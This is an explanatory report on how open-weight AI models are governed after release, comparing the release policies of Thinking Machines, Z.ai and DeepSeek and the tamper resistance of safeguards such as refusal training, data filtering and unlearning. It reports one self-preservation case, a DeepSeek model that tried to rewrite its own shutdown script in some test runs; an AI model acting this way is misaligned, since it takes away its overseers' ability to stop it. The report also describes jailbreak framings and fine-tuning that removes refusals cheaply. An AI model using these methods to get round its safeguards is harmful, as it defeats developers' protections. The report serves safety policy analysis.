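# Decentralised stewardship of open-weight AI models: what developers, platforms and independent testers can and cannot ensure

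## What is an open-weight model, and who is responsible for it after release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, whose parameters stay on the developer's servers and which people use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). After an open-weight model is released, no single body controls it. Its safety then depends on what the developer did before release, the rules of the websites that distribute it, the companies and individuals who run it, and the outsiders who test it. How well this arrangement works matters most for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, chiefly in cyberattack, biology, chemistry, mass manipulation or loss of human control.

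### Weights, downloads and fine-tuning

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The file contains no list of facts or rules that someone could read and delete. Anyone with the file, a powerful enough computer and some freely available software can run the model.

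Most people get the file from Hugging Face, a public website where developers upload models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at over three million a month.

Running a downloaded model on one's own machines is called self-hosting. The hardware required varies widely. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the best model available at each level of equipment on a common capability index. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below. But what modest hardware can run keeps changing. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, and *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) noted that it runs on two Mac Studios, desktop computers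 that Apple sells to the general public.

Self-hosting appeals to users with private data. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University told the business outlet KrASIA that a Chinese open model running on a user's own infrastructure cannot send that user's data to Beijing. "You have full control over the model," he said in *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. Users with bad intentions have the same control, and the developer will never see their requests.

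Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on extra data to suit it to a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, for example. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop the non-profit coalition held with the code-sharing site GitHub. It can also make a model less safe by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on commonly used, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training.

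Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and at Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. They argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. This is less reassuring when it comes to running a model, because two desktop computers can run one of that size, though fine-tuning it takes a good deal more computing power.

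*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that users do extensive work on each release. They fine-tune the model, compress it to fit smaller machines, write software to run it, and carry out their own evaluations. Within weeks, one model name may therefore refer to many files made by different people, and a statement about the safety of the original may not hold for the modified versions.

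People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, uses the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI. The formal definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as requiring that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they have enough information about the training data to do so. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe this definition requires. Some developers go part of the way, such as Nvidia, which publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Missing information about training data matters for safety because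 outsiders can test what an open-weight model does but usually can't check what went into it. If a developer reports having removed dangerous biology texts from the training data, others mostly have to trust the claim.

Most leading open-weight developers in late 2026 are Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, Meta offers Muse Spark Open, and OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025. These Chinese and American models trail the best closed ones by months. The gap is about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked first among them.

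### What a developer can do after launch, and what it gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, which gives the developer nearly all of its power after launch. The developer can run filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down the accounts behind them, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

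The developer of a closed model can also monitor its use over time. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic required that it keep customer data for thirty days so that its staff could study jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording or set-up that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones quickly. The controls on a closed model therefore fail sometimes too, but the developer has another chance to stop misuse after each failure.

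Two cases show how far a developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive against giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken, because the jailbreak it believed had prompted the order had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. Whether or not the order was justified, a single directive was enough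 to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI has no comparable powers over gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to do harm directly, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. A self-hosted model sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has nothing to filter or monitor and no account to ban. The developer can still write a patch, but it arrives as a new file, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep the old one. Tse and colleagues observe that such updates work only where people downstream choose to adopt them.

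A developer can try to withdraw an open-weight model by deleting its own download page. This makes the model harder to find, but Casper and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Each copy is identical to the original and needs no key or connection to run. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never undo that release.

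A developer may also offer its open-weight model as a paid service, and for those customers it keeps every power described above. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to companies running models, had open weights. Much of the everyday use of these models therefore runs through servers whose operators could filter it. However, these figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, and a person planning serious harm has good reason to prefer a private machine.

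### Two kinds of safeguard

Developers train some protections into the weights themselves, most importantly the tendency to refuse harmful requests. These model-level safeguards come with the download. A company serving a model can also run system-level safeguards around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, but these stay on the company's servers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password. A model with ordinary safety training will refuse, which is a model-level safeguard. The person then presents the request as a scene from a crime novel, and the model writes the email. On a closed service, a system-level safeguard such as an output filter may recognise the fake bank notice and block it before it reaches the screen. Monitoring is another system-level safeguard. If the same account tries twenty more versions that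 evening, monitoring may detect the pattern, and the company can close the account. If the person runs the same weights on a home computer, the model still refuses the plain request, but the company's filter and monitoring are absent, so the person can use the crime novel version as often as they like.

A model's refusals also depend on its weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this laborious.

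Some developers publish system-level safety tools alongside their models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a downloadable model that classifies content for safety, and Meta offers a similar one named Llama Guard. These tools help companies that choose to put them in front of the models they serve. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable, but say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

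OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many different people would build systems around gpt-oss and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. These decisions matter more as models begin to act as agents. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who sees much of the danger in the surrounding software that lets a model run code or open files. After an open release, people the developer has never heard of may write that software.

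### Who controls what

According to Tse and colleagues, open release moves the capacity for oversight from the original developer to the people downstream. The result is decentralised stewardship, in which developers, platforms, users and outside testers make separate, mostly voluntary efforts to keep released models safe, with no central controller. The term "stewardship" may be generous, since nobody appoints the stewards and most of them can stop at any time. Many researchers and small firms also value open models for the lack of central control.

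Partnership on AI mapped the roles in this arrangement and asked which safety measures those in each role could take. The table below broadly follows that map and adds third-party testers, which are organisations that evaluate a model they did not develop.

| Actor | When it can act | What it controls | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mainly before release | Training data, safety training, its own tests, the licence, the decision to publish | Copies that others already hold |
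| Hosting platform, such as Hugging Face | From the upload onwards | Which files it lists and on what conditions; removal | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Company that serves the model | At every request | Filters, monitoring, bans, the choice of version | People who self-host or go to another company |
| Person who modifies the model | Any time after download | Further training, keeping or removing safeguards, whether to share the result | What others do with a shared version |
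| Third-party tester | Before release if the developer allows it; freely afterwards | What it measures and what it publishes | The decision to release, and every existing copy |

A hosting platform distributes a model's files, while a serving company runs the model and returns its answers. One firm may do both and so have both sets of powers. With a closed model, a single company may fill nearly every role in the table. Partnership on AI considers this arrangement simpler to govern, but says it reduces visibility and concentrates control.

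Partnership on AI illustrates how the roles can work together with the example of sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen such material out of the training data. The developer and those who adapt the model can add content filters, a hosting platform can remove models that someone has tailored to produce these images, and app makers can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. Any of these steps would help, but none obliges anyone else to take the next one. Partnership on AI warns that when the actors in a chain have different incentives and levels of awareness, some responsibilities can go unmet.

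Casper and colleagues point out that repeated modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, make it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. For example, a developer in one country might publish a model with sound safety training. A volunteer in another country fine-tunes it to write better code and unknowingly weakens its refusals. A start-up in a third country serves the volunteer's version because it is cheap, and one of the start-up's customers uses it for fraud. The developer had tested the original model but not the volunteer's version, the volunteer meant no harm, and the start-up assumed that somebody upstream had checked. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, can pass on facts about a model but cannot divide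 responsibility between its makers and its users.

Partnership on AI separates reckless use, which comes from ignorance or carelessness, from deliberate misuse. The volunteer and the start-up were reckless, and better guidance, a ready-made filter or a published test result might well have changed what they did. The fraudster would have ignored all three. To counter people like that, Partnership on AI looks partly to measures outside the model, such as biosecurity protocols and public preparedness. Of the parties in the table, only the developer can keep the weights from them entirely, and only by not publishing the weights.

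## How do developers decide whether to publish weights?

The company that trained a model usually decides alone whether to publish its weights. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, then published larger and larger versions over the next nine months. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked them within about a week, and that July Meta let almost anyone download the successor. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models for further safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were out. It released them in August after fine-tuning its own model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

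Since then, a few developers have begun to explain publicly how they decide. They differ considerably in how much they test and disclose, but most rely on comparing the new model with models that anyone can already download.

### Thinking Machines' test for Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the American company's decision to release two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered ease of use, because Inkling handles images and sound as well as text and users can readily adapt it. These features might put an existing harmful ability within reach of more people even if Inkling was no more capable than its rivals.

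The company began with three sets of its own tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings, since a model that can recite facts about a pathogen may still be useless to someone planning an experiment. The second covered ordinary misuse, in plain requests and in tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, which shows whether a model refuses too much or too little. In all three sets, the company found both models in line with other open-weight models.

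Next, four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders or at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, for scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) and for signs that the model could detect when someone was testing it. Only FAR.AI and Apollo Research looked for abilities that could enable severe harm.

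According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding is very different from the first and offers little reassurance if anyone can remove the safeguards. The company itself says that refusals are not a durable protection in an open-weight release.

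For that reason, it next used adversarial fine-tuning. Its staff trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the hacking and weapons tests. The compliant versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This was a sensible test, and it addresses the worry that a model's refusals might hide dangerous capabilities. But training a model to comply mostly reveals what it can already do. An attacker might also train it to get better at hacking or biology, which is what OpenAI tried with gpt-oss.

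Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. In its post, the company gives no scores, does not name the models it compared Inkling with, and does not say how big a difference would have counted as material. Readers cannot check the comparison from the post, but they can download Inkling and run their own tests. The company calls its approach a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". It has promised more detail, including the conditions under which it would stop a release, and expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

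### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Inkling was a fairly easy case because stronger models were already in circulation. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, was harder. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, find security flaws and confirm that they are real. Z.ai put Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, at 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour trial, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

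Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. Until then, it planned to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards while a small group of launch partners tried the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes these as selected security partners working in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Both reports cover the announcement, so they describe what Z.ai planned to do in those two weeks, not what it achieved.

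Z.ai listed three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the download, and users can undo it. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. That restriction seems unlikely to outlast publication unless the published weights lack those functions. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

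The delay makes more sense as a head start for defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Partners with early access can look for such flaws before attackers have the same tool. But a fortnight is short, because security researchers commonly give a software maker ninety days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and users then need time to install the repair.

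Z.ai also argued that openness helps defenders, because small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have tools as good as those of large companies. There is some evidence for this. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American frontier models blocked the work. But that episode is little help in estimating how many attackers would find GLM-5.3 equally useful.

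### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, which would harm society on a large scale. The fullest account comes from the technology reporter Cheng Qian: 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes a twelve-page document in which the company recommits itself to open weights and sets conditions on publishing them. It covers four risk areas:

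- **Cyberattack:** the ability to mount attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risk:** lowering the barriers to making, obtaining or using such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large populations, or individuals whose decisions have major consequences.
- **Loss of control:** a system drifting from its intended goals and eventually escaping human control.

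In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators are to assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. All three matter for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but ability matters far more for a downloadable model, because other people can change its tendencies and leave out the protections.

DeepSeek will approve online service and open-weight release separately. It must test any candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its servers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) illustrates why with a Concordia AI evaluation from the week before, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with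 them.

However, ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek removing the guardrails around the model but doesn't mention fine-tuning to remove the model's own refusals. If DeepSeek does no such fine-tuning, its test shows only how the model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it unmodified. Thinking Machines also tested the effects of tampering.

After testing a model, DeepSeek assigns it to a tier in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models. A model with modest overall scores can still reach the top tier if it is exceptionally good at, for example, hacking.

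| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protections that preferably still work after release, tests without server-side filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
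| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A model's tier can depend on which test is used. According to Axios, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the CyberGym result would point to L3 for cyberattack, while the ExploitBench result would fit L2. Somebody would have to decide which test counted for more, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement for this rather than fixed numerical limits.

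A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable whatever other companies have released. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports five red lines across the four areas. Each describes a dangerous situation in terms of the environment where the model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For instance, a cyberattack scenario might combine a poorly defended power grid, a criminal group and a model able to write working attacks. A company that publishes weights has little influence over the environment or the source of the threat, so it would be wise to assume the worst about both.

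For an L3 model, DeepSeek must show that the risk remaining after all protections is below the red line by some margin, and must record that margin internally. The policy also requires the company to state in each model card which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. But ChinaTechNews found no commitment to publish the full margin analyses for top-tier models. Outsiders would learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but might not be able to check how wide it was or how the company worked it out.

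If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek may then pause, substitute a different version, or remove the dangerous capability. Moonshot AI similarly cut cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also promised to keep the teams that evaluate safety independent of those that manage releases. This makes it harder for people with a launch deadline to pressure the testers. The final decision still rests with a committee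 of DeepSeek's own staff, some of whom work on the product.

On 4 December, a day after publication, reporters at 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. They worked from copies saved by other people and reported no explanation from the company. Antipov (2026), in *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет*, linked on 5 December to a fourteen-page policy at a different address on DeepSeek's servers. This may be a revised version, which would make the removal fairly innocent, but the link does not establish that DeepSeek had restored the policy to its public page. ChinaTechNews, writing at about the same time, treated the policy as current and did not mention the removal.

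### The marginal-risk standard

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek rely heavily on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. OpenAI made the same comparison for gpt-oss. The comparison makes sense because almost any useful technology helps some criminals, and a developer who asked only whether a model could ever contribute to harm would publish nothing. Assessing marginal risk keeps the developer's attention on harms it can prevent.

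Small increases in capability can add up, because each release changes what is "already available". Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability, and every developer regards an increase of up to 5 points as immaterial. Over the next year, developers publish models that score 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. Each scores only 4 points more than the best model then available, so each passes. Together, the five releases raise the top score by 20 points, an increase that all of these developers would have rejected in a single release.

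More generally, if a rule permits an increase of *d* points per release, *n* releases can raise the level by *n* × *d*, and the rule doesn't limit *n*. By contrast, a fixed ceiling of 55 would have required the developer of the model scoring 56 to hold it back, however small the increase.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a test cannot reliably distinguish a score of 52 from a score of 56, a developer can honestly describe a new model that scores 56 as "comparable" to an existing one that scores 52. The next developer can then say the same of a model that scores 60, comparing it with the one that scored 56. Thinking Machines' finding that Inkling is comparable to existing models may well be right, but danger could rise a lot over a long series of such findings.

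The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. If one company publishes a model scoring 70 after hardly any testing, every other company can release one with the same score and correctly report that it adds nothing new.

DeepSeek's tiers deal with part of this. A model in L1 must be weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so L1 releases cannot raise the level. Models that raise it fall into L2 or L3 and need a red-line analysis. But the boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. Suppose the best closed model scores 70 on the hacking test and a DeepSeek model scores 72, which puts it in L3. If the best closed model scores 85 a year later, the same DeepSeek model belongs in L2, or even in L1 if somebody else has published a stronger one. DeepSeek then no longer has to document a safety margin, even though the model can do as much damage as before.

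The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, so a lot depends on how strictly DeepSeek applies them. The company also says it will record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which is right if the worry is that small increases add up. But 程 mentions no level of cumulative risk that would stop a release.

Defenders of the marginal standard have a strong argument that a company protects hardly anyone by withholding a model scoring 60 if another model with that score is already on thousands of private computers, because attackers will use that one. Withholding the model also deprives researchers and small businesses of another option, and perhaps leaves them more dependent on a less careful competitor. Even the developer of the model scoring 56 in the example could argue that a rival would have published something similar within weeks.

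This reply seems right for a model that is no better than existing ones, although publishing such a model also does little for defenders, who can already download an equally good one. The reply is weaker for a model that is slightly better. Holding that model back for a few months gives defenders that much more time, unless a competitor immediately publishes a similar one, and the developer can seldom be sure that a competitor will. If every developer expects a rival to publish anyway, each has a reason to publish first, and no company can solve that problem by examining its own model more carefully. The marginal standard is therefore a reasonable guide for a company behind the leaders, such as Thinking Machines with Inkling. It is a poor guide for a company about to publish the strongest open-weight model in the world, because that company needs a limit that does not depend on what its competitors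 do.

### Voluntary pledges

Developers could set such a limit by agreeing on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to define thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, so the pledge did not set a common limit.

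The most recent large pledge in the United States is the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models pursue the aims their developers intend) and to give the staff who oversee this enough authority. They also agreed to third-party evaluation and to have an independent board-level committee review reports on the company's controls.

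Several of the six signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish open-weight models. But Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models, were not part of this American agreement. Amazon and Thinking Machines, both American, did not sign it either. The commitments Duball describes concern how a company supervises and audits its models, and set no condition for publishing weights. A signatory could follow all of them and still release a model that a more cautious company would keep closed.

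DeepSeek's policy is more demanding on paper than the Joint Commitment in that it names conditions under which the company will not publish weights. The Joint Commitment, as Duball describes it, names none, though some signatories, including Meta and OpenAI, have set conditions for release in their own safety frameworks. But six companies made the White House commitment together and in public, while DeepSeek made its promise alone and removed the document from its website within a day.

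The consequences of a breach are slight in either case. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might have seemed the natural agency to pursue a broken public promise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

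A company that broke its pledge would risk embarrassment, lost customers and perhaps a lawsuit if somebody was harmed. These risks put more pressure on a large firm with a reputation to protect than on a start-up trying to get noticed. But once a company has published weights in breach of its pledge, it cannot recall the copies and can only do better with its next release.

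## Which safeguards can be built into the weights, and do they last?

A safeguard built into a model's weights protects against people willing to change those weights only to the extent that it survives deliberate changes, a property called tamper resistance. Developers can train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, make it "unlearn" a subject, or train it to withstand tampering. Refusal training is by far the most common of these methods and the easiest to undo.

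### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest training stage. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests answered with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it also refuses similar requests. This changes how the model responds to a request for a nerve agent recipe, but does not remove its knowledge of chemistry.

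Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden abilities back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote the passage in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly, using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone safety training within dozens of steps. They think even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its refusals.

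Refusal training is still useful because most people never alter the model they download, and a plain refusal may be enough to stop someone acting on impulse. Its main drawback in ordinary use is that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests. But it offers hardly any protection against someone willing to spend an evening removing it.

### Filtering the training data

If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model may never learn the subject. An attacker would then have to train the model on it, which should take much more work than extracting information the model already contains.

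*Deep Ignorance* tested this idea on biology. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full data and the others from filtered versions.

The filter began with a list of suspicious terms, which the team drew from about 24,000 biology documents. A program searched all the training data for these terms, and roughly 92% of documents passed. The stricter version removed the rest. In the milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This recheck used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

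The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

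The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics chips. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding the right text to train on. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and contain only harmless stand-ins, and accurate material on real weapons could be harder to assemble. This argument is more persuasive than the step count, at least when attackers lack scientific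 training, but a government weapons programme would already have the texts and the people to check them.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself.

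O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passages directly, so the model would add little. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, are better at finding and judging technical material when they have expertise in the subject. A model that knows no virology might be a poor research assistant even with web access. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote, so the value of filtering for agents that can search the web remained uncertain.

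The experiment had other limits. The models handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, but someone planning a biological attack would also need practical laboratory skill. The team could test the models only against attacks it thought of, so a better attack might need far fewer steps.

Model size may matter most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment. Bigger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this makes stricter filtering necessary. A developer that gets the filter wrong may not find out until the end of a very expensive training run.

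Other results are mixed. Lee and colleagues reached conclusions similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* with models of up to 500 million parameters, using a different method of training on curated data. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's own research as finding the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter. Model cards often omit basic details, such as how much data the developer removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed.

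Filtering training data mainly disadvantages people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. A company with a closed model could compensate by giving trusted users access to a separate library of sensitive papers, which the model would read as needed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit such a library to trusted users, because anyone can connect the model to any papers.

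### Unlearning

Developers have to filter data before training, and few with a finished model will want to pay to train another. Unlearning methods instead try to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that had done best in earlier comparisons of tamper resistance. The developer trains the model to preserve its internal activity on harmless text and to shift that activity in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, so that it can no longer make sense of the dangerous subject. Like filtering, circuit breaking had only a minor effect on general ability, but the two methods had very different weaknesses.

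| What the team did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked test questions | Better on the harder version | Better on multiple choice |
| Put sample questions and answers in the prompt | Helped somewhat | Helped more |
| Fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles | Held | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuned the model on biology text | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
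| Supplied a passage containing the answer | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result is the strongest evidence against unlearning. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialised virology, so unlearning must have left that knowledge in place. A hospital or software firm that fine-tuned such a model for its own purposes could undo the safeguard without noticing. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but it still failed when the team fine-tuned the model and supplied the answer.

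The team also tried using false information to fill the gap that filtering left in the training data. It had another AI model rewrite biology papers with either subtle errors or obvious nonsense, then mixed in the results. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but it often raised their scores on the weapons-related test. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

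### Training against tampering

In other methods, the developer simulates during training the fine-tuning that an attacker might use, and adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning works badly. Some methods add random noise to the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, or prune the parts of the network that seem to hold knowledge of those subjects.

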